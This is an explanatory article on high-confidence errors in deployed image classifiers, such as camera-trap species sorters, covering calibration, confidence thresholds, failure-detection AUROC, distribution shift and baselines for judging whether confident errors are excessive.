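# High-confidence errors in deployed image classifiers: how they differ from drift and what they indicate

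## How an image classifier reports confidence and how it is monitored

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks trained on pictures that people have labelled. Ecologists use them to sort wildlife photographs from motion-triggered cameras called camera traps, hospitals use them on scans, and online platforms use them on uploads. Along with the class, the network outputs a number between 0 and 1, called its confidence, which operators tend to read as the chance that the class is right.

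Some wrong outputs have a confidence of 0.99 or more. A few of these are expected, since a score of 0.99 means about one error in a hundred. Others occur because the images have changed since training, which engineers call drift, or because the model has a fault that produces the same error whenever a certain condition recurs. To tell these cases apart, an operator has to know where the confidence score comes from and which outputs people check.

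### From logits to a confidence score

The last layer of the network computes one raw number for each class, called a logit. A logit can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$\sigma(z)_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose a camera-trap network sorts pictures into three classes, and its logits for one picture are 6 for zebra, 2 for wildebeest and 0 for buffalo. The exponentials are 403.4, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 411.8, so the softmax values are 0.980, 0.018 and 0.002. The network outputs "zebra", and its confidence is the largest softmax value, 0.980.

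Softmax values depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to all three would leave every value unchanged. The values must also sum to 1 over the listed classes, so even a picture of a lorry has all its probability divided among zebra, wildebeest and buffalo. Nothing in the formula ties 0.980 to how often the network is right. Norouzzadeh, Nguyen and colleagues (2017) wrote in *Automatically identifying, counting, and describing wild animals in camera-trap images* that people often interpret softmax outputs as the network's estimated probabilities. Whether that interpretation holds for a given model has to be measured.

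### The acceptance threshold

Operators mostly use confidence to decide which outputs a person should look at. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule in which the system accepts the output for a picture $x$ if its score $g(x)$ is at least a threshold $\tau$, and otherwise filters the picture out. In most deployments the filtered pictures go to a human reviewer. The research literature calls this selective classification. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) describes the usual way to set the threshold. The operator runs the finished model on a small labelled set, records each output's score and whether the output was right, and picks the threshold that meets a target, such as sending no more than 20% of pictures to people or leaving no more than 5% errors among accepted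 outputs.

Norouzzadeh and colleagues trained networks on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of 3.2 million camera-trap pictures from Tanzania covering 48 species. They could label 99.3% of the pictures automatically by accepting only confident outputs, which would save an estimated 17,000 hours of human labelling. These labels were 96.6% accurate, about the same as those from teams of human volunteers. At an error rate of 3.4%, about 108,000 of the automatic labels would be wrong, and no reviewer would see them.

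*Multimodal Foundation Models for Zero-shot Animal Species Recognition in Camera Trap Images* (2023) uses the same arrangement and treats the threshold as a setting that trades human effort for accuracy. Commercial services offer this arrangement ready-made. According to AWS's *Amazon Augmented AI features*, customers of Amazon's cloud business can set a confidence threshold so that people review only the outputs that fall below it. Customers can instead have people review a random percentage of all outputs, which AWS recommends for regular audits of accuracy.

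This design therefore lets confident errors through without review, and Jaeger and colleagues call them silent failures. A threshold can also do the opposite and remove images without a confident detection from review. The Idaho Department of Fish and Game used one this way on 4.8 million pictures, most of them of empty landscape. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (2019) reports that the software dropped every picture in which it did not confidently detect an animal, which took about 80% of the pictures out of manual review. In this setup, the errors that go unreviewed are the animals the detector missed.

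Even when reviewers look at confident outputs, they may check them less carefully. For *SatoyamaCT* (2026), a benchmark of night-time infrared pictures from Japanese farmland, experts saw the model's outputs sorted by confidence, confirmed the confident ones in bulk and concentrated on the doubtful ones. They corrected 68.0% of outputs with confidence below 0.5 and only 1.15% of those at 0.9 or above. *SatoyamaCT* presents the second figure as evidence that few confident errors got past the experts. That seems a little generous, because a correction rate counts only the errors that the experts noticed, and they may have missed some when confirming outputs in bulk. The true error rate for these outputs is probably somewhat higher.

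### Calibration

High confidence alone is weak evidence of accuracy. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) describes a detector for British mammals that its developers ran on all 48,165 labelled examples in their dataset. Mean confidence was between 0.95 and 0.99 for each of the 31 classes, and only 13 detections scored below 0.4. The paper notes that these scores do not measure correctness, since "a detector can be confidently wrong". To find out how often detections with a score of 0.97 are correct, someone has to compare them with the labels.

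The standard for that comparison is calibration. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define a perfectly calibrated model as one for which

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1,}$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the class the model outputs, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. Of 100 outputs at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. No finite set of pictures can test this at every value of $p$, so in practice analysts sort outputs into bins by confidence, for instance 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. For each bin they compute the average confidence and the share of right outputs. A reliability diagram plots the second against the first. A calibrated model gives points on the diagonal, and an overconfident one gives points below it.

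Expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number. It is the average gap between accuracy and confidence over $M$ bins, with each bin $B_m$ weighted by its share of the $n$ outputs:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

For example, 1,000 outputs might fall into two bins. The upper bin holds 600 with an average confidence of 0.98, of which 93% are right, and the lower holds 400 with an average confidence of 0.70, of which 72% are right. The ECE is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.038. Because ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, it doesn't show that the model is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower. Guo and colleagues used 15 bins of equal width, so their top bin runs from 0.933 to 1 and pools outputs at 0.94 with outputs at 0.9999. A model could be well calibrated on average in a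 bin that wide and still be wrong far too often at the top of it.

When a model is badly calibrated, the commonest repair is temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a single positive number $T$ before the softmax:

$$\hat{q} = \max_k \, \sigma(z/T)_k$$

With $T = 2$, the logits of the zebra picture become 3, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.980 to 0.844. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number does not change which one is largest, so the output is still "zebra" and the model's accuracy stays the same. Engineers choose the $T$ that minimises the negative log-likelihood on labelled validation pictures that the network did not train on. This penalty grows as the model gives less probability to the true class. An overconfident model typically needs a $T$ above 1, as *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) notes, and an underconfident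 one needs a $T$ below 1.

Guo and colleagues used temperature scaling to reduce the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26% on CIFAR-100, a test set of small photographs in 100 classes. The networks they tested in 2017 were overconfident, and their paper is the origin of the common belief that modern networks are too, which no longer holds in general. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) tested more recent designs on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs in 1,000 classes, and found them underconfident on pictures like those they had trained on. One of these, ConvNeXt, had an ECE of 0.094, against 0.038 for an older and less accurate vision transformer. Temperature scaling reduced the two figures to 0.016 and 0.021, though a correction fitted on validation pictures becomes less effective as deployment pictures become less like them.

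### Ranking errors below right answers

A confidence threshold can separate errors from right answers only if wrong outputs score lower than right ones, which is a different property from calibration. The usual measure of this property is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) for failure detection. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen right output scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means that every error scores below every right answer, and 0.5 means that the scores rank them no better than chance. For example, if three right outputs score 0.99, 0.97 and 0.90 and two wrong ones score 0.95 and 0.60, the right output scores higher in five of the six possible right-wrong pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. *Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) describes the same use of the measure for medical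 images, where the task is to predict from the score alone whether the classifier got the image right.

A model can rank its outputs well and be badly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose that 80 of 100 outputs are right and score 0.99, while the 20 wrong ones score 0.97. The AUROC is a perfect 1, and a threshold of 0.98 would catch every error. Yet average confidence is 0.986 and accuracy is 0.80, and all 20 errors would alarm anyone who read the scores as probabilities. If all 100 outputs instead score 0.80, the model is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because no threshold can separate the 20 errors from the rest. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that an operator who only wants a cut-off needs good ranking but not calibration, since the operator can use validation data to choose the cut-off whatever the scores are. Calibration becomes necessary once somebody reads the score as a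 probability, for example to work out how many confident errors to expect from a model.

Researchers disagree on whether repairing calibration helps or hurts the ranking. *Two Sides of Miscalibration* (2023) disputes a claim by Zhu and colleagues that most calibration methods blur the separation between right and wrong outputs, arguing that proper techniques can help in certain tasks. The effect seems to depend largely on the method. In the tests of *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024), a version of histogram binning, which replaces each score with one value shared across its bin, gave the best calibration overall but lowered the AUROC in most cases. It left only ten or so distinct scores, so many right and wrong outputs tied.

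Rounding can also create ties among the highest confidence scores. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so when one logit leads by a wide margin, its softmax value rounds to exactly 1. For a vision transformer on the ten-class dataset CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues measured an AUROC of 94.9% with 64-bit numbers but about 86% with the usual 32-bit ones, because rounding had erased the order among the most confident outputs. Still, none of the specialised confidence scores they compared did better than the largest softmax value across a realistic range of conditions, according to a risk-coverage measure, which weighs the error rate among accepted outputs against the share accepted.

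### Kinds of shift

All these measurements come from labelled pictures collected before deployment. A difference between the training data and the pictures that arrive afterwards is called distribution shift, or drift when it develops over time. DataEval's *Distribution Shift*, part of the documentation of a software toolkit for checking datasets, starts from the joint distribution of pictures $X$ and labels $Y$, which is the chance that a given picture and label occur together. This distribution equals $P(X)P(Y \mid X)$, where $P(X)$ is how often each picture occurs and $P(Y \mid X)$ is the chance of each label given the picture. It also equals $P(Y)P(X \mid Y)$, where $P(Y)$ is how often each class occurs and $P(X \mid Y)$ is the chance of each picture within that class.

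The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between training, written $P_t$, and deployment, written $P_d$.

In covariate shift the pictures change while the right label for any given picture stays the same:

$$P_t(X) \neq P_d(X), \qquad P_t(Y \mid X) = P_d(Y \mid X)$$

For example, a camera that supplied clear daytime pictures for training may now be taking pictures in fog. The correct label for a zebra is still "zebra", but few of the training pictures showed one in fog. Jaeger and colleagues also count unfamiliar varieties of a known class, such as a breed missing from the training pictures, as this kind of change.

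In label shift the classes change in frequency while each class looks as it did before:

$$P_t(Y) \neq P_d(Y), \qquad P_t(X \mid Y) = P_d(X \mid Y)$$

The wildebeest herds migrate, and a camera that used to photograph mostly wildebeest now photographs mostly zebra.

Concept drift means that the right label for the same picture changes:

$$P_t(X) = P_d(X), \qquad P_t(Y \mid X) \neq P_d(Y \mid X)$$

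If a monitoring project moves feral dogs from the category "wild carnivore" to "domestic animal", a classifier that still labels them "wild carnivore" is now wrong, even though the camera's pictures have not changed.

Finally, a class can arrive that was never on the list. If the network knows the classes $1, \dots, K$, then

$$P_t(Y \notin \{1, \dots, K\}) = 0, \qquad P_d(Y \notin \{1, \dots, K\}) > 0$$

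When a species new to the valley appears on camera, the classifier has to label it as some other animal. Liang and colleagues point out that the classifier gets every such picture wrong, since it can only output classes from its list. They call this case label shift, which could be confused with the change in class frequencies described above. Jaeger and colleagues call it new-class shift.

Real changes rarely involve only one kind of shift. Winter, for example, adds snow to the images (covariate shift) and drives some species out of the area (label shift).

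### Why labels come late or not at all

An operator could detect most of this by comparing outputs with true labels each week, but true labels seldom arrive that often. A camera-trap picture has no true label until a person has looked at it. At the time Norouzzadeh and colleagues wrote, thousands of Snapshot Serengeti volunteers needed two to three months to label each six-month batch, so a fault that began on the first day of a batch could run for eight months before the last labels came in. Few projects have so many volunteers. A camera-trap project in North Carolina collected 2.2 million wildlife pictures between 2016 and 2019, 56% of them of white-tailed deer. *Improving ecological inference and uncertainty quantification from camera trap data* (2026) cites the effort of annotating so many deer as the reason for introducing AI scores.

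Some pictures can never be labeled. *SatoyamaCT* reports that nobody can identify the species of some animals in its video stills from a still frame alone, and it is too late to look at those animals more closely.

The acceptance threshold makes the gap worse if people review only the outputs below it, because every new label then belongs to a low-confidence picture and the operator learns nothing about errors above the threshold. AWS's *Reviewing inappropriate content with Amazon Augmented AI* describes image moderation settings that can avoid this by letting the customer have people review outputs with scores in a chosen range, which could be a high one, or a random sample. Random sampling is slow when errors are rare. If 1% of accepted outputs are wrong, a reviewer who checks 300 of them will find about three errors, enough to show that confident errors exist but too few to show what they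 have in common.

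## What counts as a high-confidence error

A high-confidence error is a wrong output whose confidence is above a stated threshold, such as 0.95. An operator can count such errors in a labelled sample, but the count means little unless the operator knows how many to expect, and the model's own scores can give a poor estimate of that number.

### Known and unknown unknowns

Interest in confident errors as a separate problem began with text classifiers. In *Beat the Machine*, Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) studied a classifier that flags web pages containing hate speech so that advertisers can avoid them. They called a wrong output a known unknown if its confidence was low and an unknown unknown if its confidence was high. Reviewing the least confident outputs finds mostly known unknowns, while random checks take a lot of work. If one page in 1,000 contains hate speech and the classifier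 gets 95% of each class right, a reviewer has to read about 20,000 random pages to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless.

Attenberg and colleagues paid people online to submit pages that would fool a classifier, paying more for errors made with higher confidence. Of the pages submitted against the hate-speech classifier, 27% produced an error, compared with 9% in a sample spread evenly over the confidence range. A quarter of the errors people found had 100% confidence. After training a new model on the submitted pages alone, the researchers concluded that the errors formed coherent groups that the classifier missed entirely. Some of that coherence may come from the participants, since a person who finds one page that earns a bonus has reason to look for similar ones.

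*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) defines the idea more formally and applies it to images as well as text. The user chooses a confidence threshold and a critical class, one where false positives have serious consequences. An unknown unknown is an input that the model assigns to the critical class with confidence above the threshold, although it belongs to another class. In the paper's example, the training pictures show black dogs and white or brown cats. Colour separates the two classes perfectly, so a network may learn to use colour alone and label a white dog "cat" with high confidence.

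Any white dog may be misclassified in the same way, so finding one such error helps a reviewer find the rest. The search method of Lakkaraju and colleagues relies on their stated assumption that errors due to biased training data cluster together. Their definition does not require clustering, so a single odd photograph that the network gets wrong at 0.96 confidence counts as much as each of a hundred misclassified white dogs.

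The number of high-confidence errors also depends heavily on the threshold. *CropCop* (2026) describes a compact classifier that sorts pictures of crops into 120 classes of plant health. The classifier made 252 errors on 16,363 test pictures. Of these errors, 82 had a confidence above 0.95, 18 above 0.99 and none above 0.999. Temperature scaling also changes the count, because it can lower the confidence of a wrong output below the threshold without correcting the output. For this reason, *CropCop* warns against comparing its counts directly with those of a larger model that uses temperature scaling.

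Early studies of two-class problems typically set the threshold at 0.65, which is low given that the larger of two probabilities can never be below 0.5. A threshold can also be too high. In *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence*, Maurer and Bennette (2018) tested a cat-and-dog classifier whose training set contained no black cats. According to their poster, the classifier's confidence exceeded its accuracy most when its confidence was between 0.75 and 0.95, so an operator who looked only above 0.95 would have missed the range where it was most overconfident.

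### Errors that the scores predict

Maurer and Bennette also objected to the threshold definition. A calibrated model is wrong on 5% of the outputs it gives with 0.95 confidence, so a reviewer who checks 100 such outputs and finds five errors has learned only that the scores are accurate. Maurer and Bennette argued that reviewers should look for errors that occur more often than the scores imply.

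To measure this, they adapted the standardized mortality ratio from biostatistics, which divides the deaths in a group of patients by the number expected from each patient's initial risk. For a set $Q$ of outputs with confidences $\hat{p}_q$, their Standardized Discovery Ratio is

$$\text{SDR} = \frac{\text{number of errors in } Q}{\sum_{q \in Q} (1 - \hat{p}_q)}$$

The observed-to-expected ratio divides the number of errors in a set of predictions by the number the set should contain if their confidence scores are accurate. A ratio of 1 means the set has as many errors as the scores imply, and a ratio of 3 means it has three times as many.

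The ratio of actual errors to the number expected from the confidence scores depends on which outputs are included. In the previous section's calibration example, the 600 outputs in the upper bin contained 42 errors against an expected 12, a ratio of 3.5. The 400 in the lower bin contained 112 errors against an expected 120. Pooling all 1,000 gives 154 errors against an expected 132, a ratio of 1.17, because the low-confidence outputs account for most of both totals. An operator who cares about confident errors should therefore compute the ratio for confident outputs alone.

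Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, prove a theorem about sufficiently large sets of outputs drawn independently and at random from the data. If the expected value of the ratio for such a set is above 1, then there is at least one confidence level at which the model is right less often than its confidence. The proof is by contradiction. If the model were right at least as often as its confidence at every level, each output with confidence $\hat{p}_q$ would have at most a $1 - \hat{p}_q$ chance of being wrong. The sum of these chances over the sample would be no larger than the denominator, so the expected ratio could not exceed 1.

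The theorem applies to the expected ratio, which is the average over many samples, so the ratio in a single small sample can exceed 1 by chance. The theorem also does not show which confidence level is at fault or why.

Calibration on random samples does not guarantee calibration on samples chosen by a search, because a search picks pictures that the classifier is likely to get wrong. Bennette and colleagues trained a cat-and-dog classifier without black cats, then applied temperature scaling on validation pictures. Random samples of its confident "cat" outputs then contained about as many errors as expected. Their search method, which looks for pictures whose output changes after an unusually small alteration, found errors at four times the expected rate in its first 20 pictures and at more than twice the expected rate after 50. A model can therefore be right 95% of the time over all its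 outputs at 0.95 confidence and much less often on the pictures that a search selects.

Bennette and colleagues think a ratio above 1 in a searched sample suggests overconfidence, though they acknowledge that it is not proof. Such a ratio seems more useful as evidence about the selected pictures, which may have something in common, than about the model's scores in general.

The ratio can also be distorted by when a reviewer stops sampling, even if the pictures are random. Suppose a reviewer checks outputs at 0.95 confidence from a perfectly calibrated model and stops at the first error. If that error is on the third picture, the reviewer has seen one error where 0.15 were expected, a ratio of 6.7. If it is on the sixtieth, the ratio is 0.33. The average over many reviews is slightly above 3, although the model makes no more errors than expected. Fixing the number of pictures in advance avoids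 this.

### Percentages with different denominators

Reports on confident errors often give a percentage whose denominator is easy to mistake. For a confidence threshold $\tau$, the share of errors that are confident is $P(\hat{p} > \tau \mid \text{wrong})$, the number of confident errors divided by the number of all errors. The share of confident outputs that are wrong is $P(\text{wrong} \mid \hat{p} > \tau)$, the number of confident errors divided by the number of all confident outputs.

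If a model gives 10,000 outputs, and 9,000 of them are above the threshold with a mean confidence of 0.98, the scores imply 9,000 × 0.02 = 180 errors among those 9,000. The table shows what happens for different numbers of errors.

| Errors among the 9,000 confident outputs | Errors among the other 1,000 | Share of errors that are confident | Share of confident outputs that are wrong | Observed-to-expected ratio |
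|---|---|---|---|---|
| 180 | 300 | 37.5% | 2% | 1 |
| 180 | 60 | 75% | 2% | 1 |
| 540 | 300 | 64.3% | 6% | 3 |

The share of errors that are confident is a bad measure of whether something is wrong, because it depends on how many errors the model makes at low confidence. With 180 confident errors and 300 others, the share is 37.5%, and the confident outputs contain exactly as many errors as their scores imply. If engineers then improve the model on difficult pictures and reduce the other errors to 60, the share doubles to 75%, although the confident outputs are no worse. With 540 confident errors and 300 others, the share is only 64.3%, although there are three times as many confident errors as the scores imply.

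Someone who relies on a classifier's accepted outputs needs to know what share of its confident outputs are wrong. This share corresponds to the rate of silent failures that Jaeger and colleagues describe.

Raw counts of high-confidence errors can mislead. *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) reports results for two text classifiers, Jev and Laya, on MASSIVE, a collection of requests to voice assistants. Jev made 43 errors above a confidence threshold of 0.8, and Laya made 27. But Jev had 735 outputs above the threshold and Laya only 89, so their error rates among confident outputs were 5.9% and 30.3%.

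A third possible denominator is the total number of outputs. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026), which tests language models on legal cases, defines its "High-Confidence Error Rate" as the percentage of all cases with a wrong answer and a self-reported confidence of at least 9 out of 10. The rate for Meta AI was 31.7%. The share of its confident answers that were wrong must be higher, unless every answer was confident. In the 10,000-output example, 180 confident errors would give a rate of 1.8%, and 540 would give 5.4%.

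### A model that is overconfident everywhere

The observed-to-expected ratio corrects for the errors that a model's scores predict, but not for scores that are always too high. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on 1,000 held-out labelled images. Mean confidence was 0.981, which implies about 19 errors. Accuracy was 92.4%, so the network made 76 errors, about 4 times the expected number.

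These pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so no drift was involved. Gogulapati reports no fault in the network and calls it overconfident "in the usual way". A ratio of 4 is normal for this model, so an operator who treated any ratio above 1 as a sign of failure would raise a false alarm on the first day of use.

With an underconfident model, like the recent ImageNet networks that Hekler and colleagues tested, the ratio can instead look normal when errors have increased. If such a model normally makes half as many errors as its scores imply, the 9,000 confident outputs in the example should contain 90 errors. If they contain 180, errors have doubled, even though the ratio is 1.

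The comparison should therefore be with the model's own past record. The validation baseline is the error rate that the model showed at each confidence level on held-out labelled data before deployment. To use it, the operator sorts outputs into confidence bins, as for a reliability diagram. If $n_b$ is the number of deployment outputs in bin $b$ and $r_b$ is the validation error rate in that bin, the comparison is

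$$\text{ratio to baseline} = \frac{\text{number of errors found}}{\sum_b n_b r_b}$$

The example model got 540 of its 9,000 confident outputs wrong, an error rate of 6%. That is ordinary if the rate was also 6% during validation, but if it was 2% then, it has since tripled.

The baseline needs a separate error rate for each score range because the mix of scores can change. Suppose that, in validation, 8% of outputs scored between 0.95 and 0.99 were wrong, and 1% of those above 0.99. A week with 2,000 outputs in the lower range and 7,000 in the upper should produce 160 + 70 = 230 errors. A week with 5,000 in the lower range and 4,000 in the upper should produce 400 + 40 = 440. The number of confident errors nearly doubles, even though the model is as reliable as before in each range. This increase isn't an excess over the baseline, though the change in the mix may still deserve attention.

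Estimating a baseline error rate for the highest scores takes a lot of labels, because errors are rare there. In Gogulapati's results, the 178 most confident outputs among the first 250 pictures of a separate labelled set contained no errors. When he applied the same confidence threshold to 10,000 test pictures, it accepted 7,079 outputs, 46 of them wrong. A run of 178 outputs without an error is quite compatible with an error rate of 1% or more, so an operator who took zero as the baseline would have mistakenly counted all 46 errors as an excess.

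The ratio for the whole model is also uncertain. Gogulapati reports an ECE of 0.0488 on the test pictures, and the gap between mean confidence and accuracy cannot exceed the ECE. With 708 errors on those pictures, the ratio there is at most about 3.2, compared with 4 on the set of 1,000. A deployment ratio slightly above 4 would therefore be weak evidence of a change in this model.

A more serious limitation is that the baseline includes any fault that already caused errors in the validation data. If a network mislabelled white dogs during validation and continues to mislabel them at the same rate, the ratio to baseline stays at 1. The comparison detects only changes since validation, so to find an older fault the operator has to look at groups of pictures separately.

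### An excess confined to one group of images

An excess of confident errors can be spread over all outputs or come from a small part of them. Suppose the baseline for the 9,000 confident outputs is 180 errors and the operator finds 540. The error rate may have risen from 2% to 6% for every kind of picture. Or 8,500 of the outputs may contain the usual 170 errors, while the other 500, all from one camera, contain 370, which is 37 times the expected 10. To tell these cases apart, the operator has to compute the ratio of observed to expected errors for each camera.

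Two experiments by Bennette and colleagues come close to this contrast. They trained one classifier on colour photographs of faces and tested it on greyscale versions. Random samples of its confident outputs contained nearly twice as many errors as expected, so the excess was broad enough to find without a special search. They trained the other classifier to distinguish cats from dogs, using a training set without black cats. Random samples of its confident outputs showed almost no excess. The errors that their search found were mostly dogs with light fur or on light backgrounds, which is consistent with the gap in the training set.

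A group can have a large excess of errors while the overall ratio is 1. If 500 outputs contain 100 errors where the baseline predicts 10, and the other 8,500 contain 80 where it predicts 170, both totals are 180. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, demonstrate this cancellation with three clusters of artificial data, making the scores too high in one, too low in another and accurate in the third. The reliability diagram for all the data looked nearly perfect, but the diagrams for separate clusters showed large calibration errors. The researchers also found such differences between groups in many, but not all, tests of language models. They did not test image classifiers, but the arithmetic is the same for any model.

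Reporting overconfidence and underconfidence separately solves only part of this problem. *V-ECE* (2026) splits calibration error into an overconfident part and an underconfident part, which add up to the total. This prevents overconfidence at one confidence level from cancelling underconfidence at another. But an overconfident group and an underconfident group can still cancel at the same level, because the method compares outputs only by their scores.

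Temperature scaling has the same limitation because it applies the same correction to any two pictures with the same logits, whatever they show. It can reduce overconfidence across all outputs, but if white dogs and brown cats both get a logit of 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", no temperature can lower the confidence for the dogs alone. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found that, in badly miscalibrated groups, corrections based only on confidence were less effective than corrections fitted to similar inputs.

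Some groups are also harder to classify than others, so each needs its own baseline. Gogulapati's network misclassified 16.3% of cats and 2.9% of automobiles, and its most common errors were labelling dogs "cat" and cats "dog". If most of its confident errors in deployment involve cats and dogs, it may just be performing as usual. A much higher error rate for confident "cat" outputs in deployment than in validation would be better evidence of a change.

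## What distribution shift does to confidence

When the data change, the error rates in the validation baseline may no longer hold. A change in how the pictures look usually lowers confidence, though by less than it lowers accuracy, and most errors still have lower confidence than most correct answers. However, a new species or a new labelling rule can produce errors with confidence as high as that of correct answers.

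### Covariate shift and calibration

*Automatically detecting data drift in machine learning classifiers* (Ackerman, Raz and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model that learned to recognise mobile phones before smartphones existed. The right label for a smartphone is still "phone", but the model was never trained on a phone without a keypad, so its accuracy drops as the new phones spread. If its confidence dropped by the same amount, an operator could still estimate the number of errors from mean confidence alone.

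In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested whether a classifier's confidence falls along with its accuracy. They trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, then ran both on test pictures with 16 kinds of artificial damage, such as blur, at five strengths each, for 80 settings per dataset. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the damage increased. The median expected calibration error (ECE), which measures the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.127 on CIFAR-10 and 0.102 on ImageNet. In the worst quarter of settings, it was at least 0.288 on CIFAR-10 and 0.164 on ImageNet. The 29-point gap on CIFAR-10 is almost certainly overconfidence, because the network was losing accuracy.

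Temperature scaling became less effective as the damage increased. The scaled CIFAR-10 network had an expected calibration error of 0.022 or less in the best quarter of settings but at least 0.180 in the worst quarter. A temperature fitted on undamaged images removes the network's overconfidence on those images but leaves much of the overconfidence that damage adds. The scaled networks were still better calibrated than the unscaled ones on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On a dataset of advertisement clicks, though, temperature scaling made the probabilities under shift worse.

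Ensembles gave the best results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They averaged the softmax values of ten networks trained separately on the same data, so disagreement between the networks lowered confidence. If five networks give "zebra" 0.98 and the other five give "wildebeest" 0.98, the average is about 0.5 for each. On ImageNet, the ensemble's median ECE was 0.032, about a third of the plain network's. A single network with twice as many filters showed no such gain, and five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble. Averaging cannot help when all ten networks make the same confident error, which may happen if they all learned it from the same gap in the training data.

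Good calibration on familiar images poorly predicted calibration on damaged ones. Ovadia and colleagues also used MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, which they rotated or moved sideways. One method they tested, stochastic variational inference, learns a range of plausible values for each weight in the network instead of a single value. It was the least accurate method on ordinary digits but made confident errors much less often than the others on the altered ones. The researchers found it hard to get working on ImageNet, and the ranking of the methods on MNIST did not hold on the other datasets.

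### More confident errors at lower mean confidence

Because confidence falls less than accuracy, confident errors can increase while mean confidence drops. The table gives figures for a hypothetical camera that takes 10,000 pictures in clear weather and 10,000 in fog.

| | Clear weather | Fog |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs above 0.95 | 8,000 | 6,000 |
| Their mean confidence | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Errors their scores imply | 160 | 120 |
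| Errors found among them | 160 | 480 |
| Other outputs | 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Their mean confidence | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Errors found among them | 600 | 2,000 |
| Mean confidence of all outputs | 0.924 | 0.848 |
| Accuracy of all outputs | 0.924 | 0.752 |

Fog lowers mean confidence by 7.6 points and accuracy by 17.2 points. The number of confident outputs drops by a quarter, but the errors among them triple, and their observed-to-expected ratio rises from 1 to 4. An operator looking only at confident errors might suspect a fault in the model, although the weather explains all of them. The share of errors that are confident hardly changes, from 21% in clear weather (160 of 760) to 19% in fog (480 of 2,480), because low-confidence errors also increase.

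In an underconfident model, such as the ConvNeXt network that Hekler and colleagues tested, the same fog would at first lower accuracy toward confidence, so the model would seem better calibrated while making more errors.

Even small changes in an image can have these effects. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) collected 3,139 sets of video frames, each set spanning well under a second, and had people confirm that the frames in each set looked alike. They scored more than 45 models on the worst frame in each set. The median drop from accuracy on one ordinary frame per set was 16 points on one of their two datasets and 10 on the other. This measure is severe, because a model fails a set if it gets even one of about 20 frames wrong. They also show three examples in which a 152-layer network's confidence changes substantially between almost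 identical frames. A confident error on only one of several consecutive frames is therefore weak evidence of a systematic failure.

### Errors usually still rank below right answers

A classifier that is poorly calibrated under covariate shift can still rank its outputs well, tending to give correct ones higher confidence than wrong ones. Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured how well the largest softmax value separates right from wrong outputs, as the baseline for a new error detector. They tested five networks on 77 shifted versions of ImageNet. Of these, 75 came from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of artificial damage at five strengths. The other two were ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of the classes, and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs selected because a classifier got them wrong. They also tested the networks separately on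 ObjectNet, an independently collected set of real photographs. The table gives the AUROC for failure detection.

| Network | Ordinary ImageNet | Mean of 77 shifts | ObjectNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.68 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.70 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
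| Swin-B | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

Averaged over the 77 shifts, the AUROC is only 0.02 to 0.04 lower than on ordinary ImageNet images. A randomly chosen correct prediction from the vision transformer ViT-B/16 still has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen error about 85% of the time.

This figure limits how many errors can have very high scores. Let $A$ be the AUROC and $q$ the share of errors that score above the median right output. Each of those errors scores above at least half of the right outputs. The chance that a random error outranks a random right output, which is $1 - A$, must therefore be at least $q/2$:

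$$q \le 2(1 - A)$$

If the AUROC is 0.85, at most 30% of errors can have higher confidence than the median correct output. If an operator checks a random sample and finds that 60% of the errors do, the AUROC on that sample is at most 0.70. This is well below the average for any of the five networks, which is the main reason to call a concentration of errors at the top of the confidence range unusual.

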